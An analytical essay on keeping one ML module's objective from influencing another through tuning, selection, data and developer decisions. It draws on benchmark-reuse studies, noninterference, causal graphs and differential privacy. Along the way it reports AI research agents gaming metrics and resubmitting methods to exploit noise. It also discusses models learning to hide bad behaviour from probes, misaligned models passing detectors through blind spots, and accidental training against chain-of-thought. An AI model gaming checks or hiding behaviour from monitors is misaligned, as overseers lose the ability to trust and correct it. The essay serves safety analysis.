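MacDermott wrote that developers can overfit to validation data, but that this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting in training. Machine learning researchers have good evidence on this because they have tuned models against the same public test sets for years.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the best model's lead over AlexNet, an early neural network, grew from 26.4 points on the old images (82.9% against 56.5%) to 28.2 on the new ones (72.2% against 44.0%). If developers had fitted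 their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning.

Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. When they chose the images that the largest share of human labellers had matched to the right category, accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than on the original set. They could not rule out that reuse of the original set had lowered every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

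Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It randomly divides each test set into a public part, which determines the ranking during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions with up to 35,000 submissions each. The scores usually agreed closely. The best submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effects were typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy. The large gaps came mainly from competitions whose test sets were very small (one had 90 public examples) or were not split truly at random. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still describes these results as surprising.

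More recent evidence is mostly similar. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for searches that had chosen a worse model because it happened to do well on the validation data, and found none in about 60% of runs. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found little overfitting over 200 search steps.

### Why reuse does so little harm

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that successful training strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. Such a description is too short to encode the quirks of a particular test set. They tested this with AI agents, which suit the test better than human researchers because a fresh agent knows nothing about an earlier run except what its prompt contains.

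One agent developed models on eight tasks, seeing a validation score after each attempt. A second agent compressed each successful strategy into a short prompt, and a third tried to reproduce the result from that prompt and the training data alone. With prompts of at most 32 tokens, the third agent came close to or beat the original score in 38 of 41 cases. In one language-modelling run with about 30 non-default choices, performance held up with a 16-token prompt but dropped sharply with an 8-token one. Replacing the first agent's numerical score with a single bit, indicating only whether it had beaten its previous best, made little difference.

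The researchers then gave the agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was now more than 10% better than the score on separate data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. These gains disappeared when another agent worked from a short description.

A standard bound explains why short descriptions help. If developers' decisions can lead to at most $M$ different models, and chance alone determines which $n$ examples are in the test, then with probability $1-\delta$ the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy is, for every one of those models, at most

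$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the gap between one model's test accuracy and its true accuracy is at most 1.9 percentage points. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow up to 1,024 models, but this raises the bound to only 3.3 points. For 150 decisions the bound is 10.4 points, though actual gaps are usually much smaller.

These results show that years of selection on ImageNet scores made models better at recognizing images that nobody had tested them on. This is reassuring about benchmarks, but it also means that the models were not isolated from the objective behind the test. Developers' choices passed that objective on to them, with little noise from the test itself. A brief instruction can also have a large effect. In the search over five penalties, "set the penalty to 2" was enough to move $a$ from 3 to 1.

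The retests also provide little evidence about blind spots. Recht and colleagues chose and labelled their new images in the same way as the old ones, so a model that exploited a flaw in that process would have done well on both. The misaligned models that pass MacDermott's test might likewise pass any number of new questions of the same kind. Evidence of little overfitting supports his claim about validation only to the extent that the detector's mistakes are random.

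### Selecting for a leaderboard

Selection can raise a reported score without changing the model. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

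To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Their simulation of repeated testing also shows a benefit, but the paper gives its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

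Choosing between identical copies inflates the score but does not change the released model, so it does not weaken isolation. Choosing between different versions can change what the company releases, and access to Arena's data can change the model much more. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena scores, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. There was little benefit on other tasks. A gain mostly limited to what the leaderboard measures is closer to what a blind spot would produce than anything in the ImageNet or Kaggle results.

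### Interpretability as a held-out test

Critics of Goodfire's use of probes as rewards wanted to keep interpretability for testing. One commenter argued that if developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still examine its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning too, they can still examine its internal activations. But if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to hide it, and they have nothing else to examine.

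The researcher who defended training with model internals replied that "internals" covers many tools. Training against a linear probe might leave nonlinear probes intact, and breaking the probe for one concept might not affect the others. The researcher was more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe during training, because these methods push the model towards representations that no probe can read. The researcher also questioned whether a reliable test existed yet to protect, since they knew of no lie detector for AI models that they trusted.

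The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and thought that anyone who wants to use such a method should have to show that it is safe. The defender replied that other researchers could easily test whether a method hides bad behaviour, and considered such tests a high priority. Both sides can be right, since only experiments can show which tools keep working, and companies might not wait for the results.

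However, a tool kept out of the training code can still affect training through developers' choices. Suppose developers examine a finished model with a lie detector, find a problem, change the training data, and examine the next model with the same detector. The detector never supplies a gradient or a reward, but after several rounds the developers will have settled on a training recipe whose models pass it. By the earlier arithmetic, the value of a pass then depends on whether the changes fixed the problem or only stopped the detector from detecting it.

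A test that reports only pass or fail gives developers little information, so it should lose its value slowly. An interpretability tool that shows where in the network a problem arises gives them much more. This makes it easier to fix the cause, but also easier to remove the sign of the problem and leave the cause in place. I know of no evidence about which happens more often.

### AI agents that run the experiments

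AI agents can now carry out the whole loop of proposing a change, training a model and reading the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and submit the model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores on three to five benchmarks and the result of a check on general ability.

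The agents never saw the test questions, but they could read their own earlier scores and a leaderboard of one another's methods. In a comparison on flattery, agents that could read one another's results closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for agents that could not. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is consistent with past scores helping to shape later methods.

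Chen and colleagues kept two further tests away from the agents. The first was an additional benchmark for each problem, on which the top-ranked method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent test of the method they chose. The second test, Petri, remained independent because nobody used its results to select methods. Petri is an automated audit that simulates difficult situations to draw out bad behaviour. On almost every problem, the chosen method did better in this audit than the untrained model.

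This is some evidence that repairs made by adapting to a test can be genuine. It also suggests that the variety of tests matters, since methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalize. Several benchmarks with different formats are probably less likely to all miss the same problem than a single benchmark is to miss it. But the experiments covered known problems for which public benchmarks exist, and the models were small and had no evident reason to deceive the auditors. In MacDermott's example, a misaligned model passes because the test does not detect what is wrong with it, and a second test might not detect it either.

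The agents also overtook the best idea from 28 human safety researchers after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing a score, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per problem. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and note that taking the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result. Some of the agents' advantage may come from the feedback loop itself, as it did for the developer who tried ten changes in sequence.

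A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope that noise would give it a higher score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Other systems show larger gaps. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that research agents in simulated Kaggle competitions would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entries by test score instead of validation score. It attributes the gap to agents gaming their own metrics and to repeated use of the validation data. Part of the gap would exist anyway, because choosing by test score also selects entries that were lucky on the test.

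Designers of such agents must balance how thoroughly they test each candidate against how many candidates they search. In *RoboPhD* (2026), cutting the validation set for one automated search from 200 examples to 100 let it explore about 13 candidates instead of 7 within the same budget. Test scores improved in all eight comparisons, so the benefit of more search outweighed the loss of accuracy in validation.

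Agents enlarge the developers' loop because they can try far more changes at lower cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. Agents can also be easier to isolate than people, because a new agent can start with no memory of past results, as in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. The system's designer decides whether it does. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a memory file and a shared forum because this helped them make progress.

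In another experiment, Petri itself supplied the score. Over about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the search optimized for Petri's score, Petri could no longer serve as an independent check, as it had before.

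*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Running more candidates through the same test makes such errors more likely to determine the outcome. With MacDermott's numbers, about 14 aligned and 14 misaligned models would pass out of 150 candidates. Choosing at random among those that pass would give an aligned model half the time. If the misaligned models pass by exploiting the test and so score slightly higher, choosing the top score would almost always select a misaligned model.

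## How optimization isolation can be defined and measured

Module A can depend on module B's objective through rewards, training data, hyperparameter searches and developers' decisions. In each case, a different objective for B would have led to a different A. Optimization isolation can therefore be defined as the absence of this dependence, without listing every channel. Most of the tools for making this definition precise and measuring partial isolation come from research on computer security, causality and privacy.

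### The strict definition

Let $L_B$ be B's objective and $\theta_A$ be A's final parameters. A is isolated from B if, for any two objectives $\ell$ and $\ell'$ that B might have had,

$$P\big(\theta_A \mid do(L_B = \ell)\big) = P\big(\theta_A \mid do(L_B = \ell')\big).$$

The notation $do(L_B = \ell)$ comes from research on causality. It means that somebody sets B's objective to $\ell$ before work begins and lets everything else follow, including the training runs, the searches and the developers' decisions.

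The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. If A trains on one randomly drawn data point at a time, $a$ differs between runs even when B's objective stays the same.

It also has to cover many objectives, since a leak can go undetected with a single pair. For example, suppose the developer starts at $a = 4$, saves a copy of $a$ after every step, and keeps the best one for B. The developer keeps the last copy, near 3, whether B's loss is $(a-1)^2$ or $(a-2)^2$. The leak shows up only with a loss such as $(a-5)^2$, for which the developer keeps the first copy, at 3.8.

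Setting B's objective is different from observing it. A company that cares about speed might give both modules objectives that reward speed. Across many companies, A's parameters would then be correlated with B's objective even if neither module influenced the other. Replacing B's objective without changing the company's preferences removes this correlation.

Isolation in this sense is one-way, so B may still depend on A. It also doesn't imply that A is good, since a developer who always sets $a$ to 7 fully satisfies the definition.

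### Noninterference in computer security

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference, a computer security property with the same structure. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. For example, if the first group's commands for creating, changing and deleting a file are noninterfering with a user, that user always reads the same contents. If the file did not exist at the start, the user never learns that somebody created it.

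Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the definition with a function called purge. Let $\alpha$ be the full sequence of commands that a system receives, and let $\text{purge}(\alpha)$ be the same sequence without the forbidden group's commands. The system is secure if the protected user gets the same output either way:

$$\text{output}(\alpha) = \text{output}(\text{purge}(\alpha)).$$

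Goguen and Meseguer were writing about users and files. Neither they nor Rushby treats B's objective as the secret input and A's parameters as the protected output. That extension fits Goguen and Meseguer's framework fairly well, though, because they intended it to cover partly or even entirely manual systems, and a development process that includes people is at least partly manual.

Rushby's criticism of earlier security models also applies to stop-gradients. Those models defined security by a mechanism, namely rules about who may access what. They gave no guidance when the mechanism was inadequate, and a system could obey the rules while being obviously insecure. Noninterference instead specifies the result a mechanism must achieve. Gradient isolation likewise describes a mechanism, and a system can have it while B's objective still determines A.

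Noninterference also depends on what the system is taken to include. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) studied whether Google used information about website visitors to choose advertisements. They point out that Google alone might not let a visitor's information affect the ads, while Google and its advertisers together do. Google could pass the information to an advertiser, who then changes what it sends back. Similarly, a training run can be noninterfering on its own but not when the system includes the developer who decides which run to keep.

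Sometimes developers want to allow influence only through specified routes. In Rushby's example of an encryption device, messages may pass from the private side to the public side only through the encryption unit or through a bypass that carries the address headers. The corresponding requirement for modules would be that B's objective may affect A only through a named channel, such as a reviewed change to A's specification. Rushby shows that defining this kind of restriction correctly is surprisingly difficult, and says that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was wrong.

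### Arrows between decision rules

Noninterference describes whether influence exists but not which paths it takes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to map those paths. The paper aims to identify agents, which it describes roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

The main example is a mouse that steps left or right on ice. It has a 0.75 probability of landing on the side it chose, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. If somebody changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this, stepping right gets the cheese only 30% of the time, and the mouse switches to the left.

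An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event, such as the mouse's step or its final position. A mechanised causal graph adds a second variable for each event, called its mechanism, which describes how the event depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule and the probability that the cheese is on the right are both mechanisms. An arrow from the cheese probability to the decision rule means that the mouse's rule would adapt if the cheese's usual location changed.

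Kenton and colleagues find these arrows by leave-one-out experiments. They hold every mechanism fixed except two, change one of those, and see whether the other responds. The search over penalties in the one-number system shows what such an experiment would find:

- If B's loss changes from $(a-1)^2$ to $(a-5)^2$ and the search runs again, the chosen penalty goes from 2 to 0 and $a$ goes from 1 to 3.
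- If the experimenter makes the same change but holds the penalty at 2, $a$ stays at 1.

B's loss therefore has no direct arrow to A's parameters, but it does have a path to them through the search. Optimization isolation requires that no such path exist. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning. A change in how actions affect the world has no direct arrow to the actor's decision rule, because the actor responds only to the critic's output. The change still affects the actor indirectly, by altering that output.

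A path can also depend on how developers obtained a component. Tom Everitt and others had earlier proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram suggested that the recommender would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, point out that this depends on where the user model came from, which the original diagram did not show. If developers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and so the recommender's policy.

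B's objective has to be replaced before A's development starts, because the change cannot affect A's parameters once training is over and they are frozen. Similarly, a finished thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but designers who had known about this would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analysis of goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that created the system.

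The results from these graphs depend on which variables are included, and Kenton and colleagues give advice on choosing variables but no procedure for it. Someone who leaves the developer's choice among runs out of the graph may wrongly conclude that A is isolated. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism, with an example in which the algorithm finds an agent when the model includes mechanism variables but finds none when the model leaves them out, although the two models are essentially the same. It also objects that the method gives only yes-or-no answers, and proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead. Isolation needs a continuous measure too, because few real projects would meet the strict definition.

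### Two ways to measure partial isolation

One measure is the mutual information between B's objective and A's parameters, $I(L_B; \theta_A)$. Suppose somebody picks B's objective at random from a list and then runs the whole development process. The mutual information is the average number of bits an observer learns about the objective from seeing A's parameters. It is zero if the strict definition holds for every objective on the list. If B's objective can affect A only through the choice of one run among 100, the mutual information cannot exceed $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits.

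The other measure comes from differential privacy, a standard for analyzing personal data without revealing much about any one person. It requires that changing one person's record should barely change the distribution of the results. With B's objective in place of the record, the requirement is that for every pair of objectives and every set $S$ of possible parameters,

$$P\big(\theta_A \in S \mid do(L_B = \ell)\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(\theta_A \in S \mid do(L_B = \ell')\big) + \delta .$$

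The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the probability of any result can be multiplied, and $\delta$ allows a small exception.

Both measures were invented for other purposes, so applying them to training objectives extends the published work. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) give this extension some support in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. They show that differential privacy is best understood as a limit on the size of a causal effect, and note that it is identical to noninterference when $\varepsilon = 0$. They also suggest that researchers have found uses for differential privacy outside privacy because their real aim is to limit effect sizes.

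Suppose a developer has two finished copies of A, with $a = 1$ and $a = 3$. B's loss is equally likely to be $(a-1)^2$, which is lower for the first copy, or $(a-5)^2$, which is lower for the second. With probability $p$, the developer picks the copy that gives B the lower loss.

| $p$ | Mutual information | $\varepsilon$, with $\delta = 0$ | Average $a$ under each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | Unlimited | 1 and 3 |
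| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 2.20 | 1.2 and 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 bits | 0.41 | 1.8 and 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 | 2 and 2 |

At $p = 0.6$, no result is more than 1.5 times as likely under one loss as under the other. This applies to every property of A, including ones nobody has thought to measure. If 1% of development processes would give A some hidden flaw under one loss, at most 1.5% would do so under the other.

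Mutual information offers no such guarantee, because it depends on how likely each objective is. If the second loss had a probability of one in a thousand, the mutual information could not exceed about 0.011 bits, even if switching to that loss always moved $a$ from 1 to 3. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that differential privacy limits mutual information but that the converse fails. However, *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) proves that requiring a form of this limit to hold for every probability distribution over the inputs is equivalent to the version of differential privacy that includes $\delta$.

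The exception $\delta$ is necessary in most realistic cases. If $a$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and swapping B's loss moves its mean by only 0.1, extreme values of $a$ can become many times more likely, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers them all. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a $\delta$ of about 0.0005 is enough.

Limits on separate channels add up. Tschantz, Sen and Datta describe a mother and son who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. A change in the mother's health status could alter both their answers, so its effect on the result could be twice the limit for one answer. Similarly, if B's objective reaches A through both the training data and the choice of penalty, and each channel has a limit of $\varepsilon$, the combined limit is $2\varepsilon$. Limits also add up over repeated choices, so ten in a row at $p = 0.6$ could make some sequence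 of choices 58 times as likely under one loss as under the other.

Neither measure shows how far A moves. If the two copies had been at 2.99 and 3, the bits and $\varepsilon$ values in the table would be the same.

### What private tuning can guarantee

Researchers in differential privacy have studied how much the choice of a training run can reveal about the training data. Their training methods add noise to limit the effect of any one person's data on a single run, but the choice of which run to keep also depends on the data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows that setting hyperparameters from non-private runs can leak private information. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the leak is modest if every candidate run is itself private.

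Suppose a developer trains a fixed number of runs, say 100, each meeting the requirement with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and never keeps a flawed run if a sound one is available. A flawed model then comes out only if all 100 runs have the flaw. If changing one record multiplies the chance of a flaw in each run by $e^{0.1}$, it multiplies the chance that all 100 have it by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That outcome may still be extremely rare, so accounting methods that allow a small $\delta$ give a smaller overall $\varepsilon$. According to *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2021), the overall $\varepsilon$ under a standard method of this kind grows with the square root of the number of candidates.

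Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found algorithms for choosing among candidates whose scores are themselves private. One way to get a good guarantee is to make the number of runs random. After each run, the developer stops with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise trains another. At the end, the developer releases the run with the best score. Let $q$ be the probability that a single run gives a particular result, and let $Q$ be the probability that it gives a better one. The probability of releasing that result works out as

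$$\frac{\gamma\,q}{\big[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,Q\big]\,\big[\gamma + (1-\gamma)(Q+q)\big]} .$$

Changing one record can multiply or divide $q$ and each bracket by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most $e^{3\varepsilon}$, however many runs the developer makes on average. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about 1.35. *Optimal Locally Private Nonparametric Classification with Public Data* (2023) describes the factor of 3 in the exponent as using two thirds of the privacy budget for selection, and credits Papernot and Steinke with a much tighter bound for methods that use a random number of runs.

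Later papers disagree somewhat about how much privacy is lost through private tuning. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, say that these methods still commonly raise $\varepsilon$ considerably. They reduce the increase by tuning on a random subset of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the full set. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, confirm that the bound for private selection is tight in general. But when they audited hyperparameter tuning itself, even a strong test detected much less leakage than the bound allows.

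These guarantees transfer poorly from one person's record to a whole objective. To use them in the one-number system, a developer would have to add enough noise to B's scores that swapping B's loss would make little difference to them. Among the five penalties, changing the loss from $(a-1)^2$ to $(a-5)^2$ alters a score by up to 19.2. The standard recipe for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ then adds noise with an average size of 192, while the original scores differ from one another by at most 4. The selected run would be nearly isolated from B's objective, but only because the penalty was chosen almost at random, so the selection would no longer help B.

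Private tuning is more useful for limiting the effect of small changes to B's objective. If B's preferred value moved only from 1 to 1.01, no score would change by more than 0.04, and noise with an average size of 0.4 would be enough. With that much noise, the search could still avoid the worst penalty but could not reliably tell the best three apart.

### Limiting what repeated tests reveal

Developers can also limit how much they learn from each test result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a reusable holdout, a set of test data that an analyst can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst works freely with the training data and uses Thresholdout to check each result. If the holdout and training results are close, Thresholdout only confirms this, which gives the analyst a single bit of information. The analyst learns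 more only when the two disagree. The guarantee that the holdout can be reused comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one holdout example can affect Thresholdout's answers.

Competition organizers have a similar problem, because participants can adapt their entries to the leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) note that organizers often respond with poorly understood measures, such as rounding scores or limiting how often people can submit. Their algorithm, the Ladder, displays a new score only if an entry beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. They prove that the displayed scores stay accurate even when every entry depends on earlier scores. The algorithm also worked well on real entries from a Kaggle competition and withstood practical attacks. It is weaker against participants with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*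 (2015) finds that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many examples.

Both methods protect the test examples but not the objective that the test measures. As with reused benchmarks, an analyst can keep changing A to reduce B's loss, and the methods guarantee only that the reduction is genuine.

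Coarse feedback can still weaken the influence of B's objective. Suppose a developer tries the five penalties in increasing order, and a Ladder updates the displayed loss for B only when it improves by more than 1. The true losses are 4, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.16, but the developer sees 4 and then 1 four times. The developer sees no reason to prefer a larger penalty and keeps 0.5, which gives $a = 2$. The full scores would have led to $a = 1$. The Ladder therefore halved the movement in this case, but it still revealed the first improvement, which was larger than the margin.

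### A swap test for the one-number system

The most direct way to measure isolation is to replace B's objective and repeat the whole process. Suppose A's runs vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a developer does ten runs and keeps the one with the lowest B loss. An outside experimenter, who hasn't been told how the developer chooses, wants to know whether A depends on B's loss. The experimenter could compare the following conditions.

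| Condition | B's loss | Choice among ten runs | Expected $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(a-1)^2$ | As usual | 2.23 |
| Swap | $(a-5)^2$ | As usual | 3.77 |
| Same loss, new label | $(a-1)^2$ | As usual | 2.23 |
| Rescaled loss | $10(a-1)^2$ | As usual | 2.23 |
| Choice at random | Either | Without B's scores | 3 |

The condition with a new label shows how much $a$ varies when nothing relevant has changed. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier study of online advertising that used the same control. Its researchers posed twice as one kind of visitor and once as another, because the ads would have differed somewhat even between visits by the same kind of visitor. The condition with a random choice tests whether the developer's selection explains the difference. If $a$ still changed with B's loss when the choice was random, another channel would have to exist.

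Rescaling B's loss makes no difference here because it does not change which run has the lowest loss. It would matter if the training program clipped both modules' gradients together, since a larger gradient for B would then shorten A's steps. A test therefore needs swaps that change the size of B's loss as well as swaps that change what that loss rewards.

Each result in the comparison must come from a complete repetition, with ten new runs and a new choice. Counting the ten runs as ten separate results would be a mistake, because B's loss affects which run is chosen. The experimenter should also assign the losses to the repetitions at random, so that a change in hardware or staff does not coincide with the swap.

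Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test for analyzing such results because it assumes little about how the system works. Suppose the experimenter runs the original condition and the swap four times each. There are 70 ways to divide eight results into two groups of four. If B's loss made no difference, the chance that the original condition would get the four lowest values is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. The expected gap between the conditions is large compared with the variation in the chosen runs, so the original condition would almost always get the four lowest values.

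A test can also miss the influence of B's loss if it compares only averages. If that loss were $(a-3)^2$, the developer would keep the run closest to 3, and if it were $-(a-3)^2$, the developer would keep the run furthest from 3. The average is 3 in both cases, but the spread differs, so comparing the spread would reveal the influence.

A clear difference is good evidence against isolation, but finding none is only weak evidence for it. If the developer looks at B's loss in only one project out of 20, there is a 60% chance that they won't look at it in any of ten repetitions with the swapped loss. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no method that uses only a system's inputs and outputs can establish noninterference with certainty, because the system might behave differently on an untried input. They therefore offer their experiments as a way to get statistical evidence of influence, and leave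 detecting noninterference to future work.

Proving noninterference requires access to the system's internal steps. Rushby gives a version of the "unwinding theorem", which reduces the proof to conditions on single steps. The forbidden group's steps must leave the protected user's view of the system unchanged. If two states look the same to that user, every other step must lead to states that also look the same to that user. An engineer might be able to check these conditions for a training program, but not for the people who decide how to use it.

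### Why real projects are hard to test

The eight repetitions above take 80 training runs instead of the usual 10, not counting controls. This would be too expensive for a large model. Developers could test a smaller model first, but its runs might vary more or less than the large model's, and selection would then have a different effect. They could also rerun only the later stages of training, but this would miss any influence on the earlier stages.

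In a large network, two runs with different seeds usually end with very different weights, so a small effect of B's objective is easy to miss. Developers could instead compare the models' answers to a fixed set of questions. If the distribution of answers changes with B's objective, the distribution of parameters must have changed too. But if the answers stay the same, the parameters could still differ in ways that don't affect those answers.

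Human decisions cannot be rerun exactly, because an experimenter cannot make developers forget the first version of B's objective before showing them the second. Tschantz and colleagues had a similar problem, since they could not reset Google to an earlier state between experiments. Separate teams could each work with one version of the objective, but teams differ in skill and habits, so the experiment would need many of them. Developers who knew about the test might also choose differently.

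Teams that talk to one another could also affect one another's results. Tschantz and colleagues found that this happened even with separate web browsers. In one experiment, the main browser received 37 different ads when it ran alone and 25 when others ran alongside it. A permutation test can still show that an effect exists under these conditions, but it cannot measure how large the effect would be if the teams had no contact.

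AI agents make parts of the test more practical, because an experimenter can start each one with the same instructions and no memory of earlier results. Two groups of agents could develop A from the same starting point, one while B keeps its original objective and the other while B has the replacement. But the test can detect only influence that enters after that starting point, and the agents' instructions and any pretrained model they start from may already reflect years of work on B's original objective.

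## What a working boundary would require, and what it costs

A team that lacks the resources to repeat a project with a different objective can try to build isolation in from the start. It needs a containment boundary, a set of technical and procedural barriers that together keep module B's objective from affecting module A. Six rules cover the channels described so far, and breaking any one of them can be enough to move $a$ away from 3.

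### Parameters and optimizer state

A and B should share no parameters or optimizer state, and A's loss should contain nothing that B computes. This rule blocks B's influence on A within a training run, including through rewards. A stop-gradient meets only part of this requirement. If a programmer adds one halfway through training, B's earlier gradients remain in Adam's running averages and still affect A's next few steps. The programmer also has to remove joint gradient clipping, shared normalization statistics and learning-rate schedules that follow the total loss. The simplest way to comply is to train A in a separate program that has no access to B.

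Large projects can break even a simple rule of this kind by accident. AI companies often try to hide a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from the graders that score its answers. If training never rewards reasoning for looking good, the reasoning is more likely to reveal bad intentions. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning to graders in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two other models, and an earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of one model's samples.

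Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests two checks. The first is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive. Such an audit would miss a fault that affects 8% of samples only about once in 4,000 times, but it would have at most a 1% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.01%. The second is to alter the reasoning in many recorded episodes, while leaving everything else alone, and see whether the reward changes. This small swap test can run automatically. Redwood Research guesses that a process to catch most such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

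### Data

Developers should finalize A's data before B acts, or sample it in a way that B cannot influence. For the robot, they could record video while it moves at random and train the predictor only on that video.

If the developers have to use data that B collected, they can sometimes correct it by reweighting. Suppose the data would have been half 5s and half 1s, but B's behaviour cut the share of 5s to a quarter. Counting each 5 twice and each 1 as two thirds of a data point brings the mean back to 3. To choose these weights, the developers need to know how much B's behaviour changed the chance of collecting each kind of data. Reweighting can't restore the 5s if B collected none.

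Even an old data set may be contaminated, because an earlier version of B may have helped produce it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous models, so a later model may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. OpenAI recommends that developers be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. With similar records, developers could identify which of A's data came from a system that B's objective had shaped.

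### Tuning and selection

The third rule is to tune and select A only on A's own measures. It applies to hyperparameters, random seeds, stopping times and the choice among saved copies. If the developer who compared five penalties had judged them by A's loss on A's own data, she would have chosen a penalty of zero and left $a$ at 3.

B's objective can still influence A through the choice of measure. Suppose someone builds A's validation set so that only a quarter of the values are 5s, because that mix seems closer to what B needs. The validation mean is then 2, and the same search picks a penalty of 0.5, which gives $a = 2$. This happens even though nobody looked at B's loss and the records contain only A's scores. Validation data therefore need the same protection as training data, and developers should write down the measure before they learn how B is doing.

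### The order of freezing

Developers should freeze A before anyone sees B's results, and keep it frozen. They first write down A's specification and the rule for choosing among runs. They then collect the data, train A, apply the rule, and record a cryptographic hash of the finished file (a short code that would change if anyone altered the file). They train or test B only after these steps. B can still adapt to A under this procedure.

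A strict freeze makes the third rule much easier to follow, since nobody can tune A on results that don't exist yet. It gives less protection when an earlier version of B exists, or when A's developers already know what B will need.

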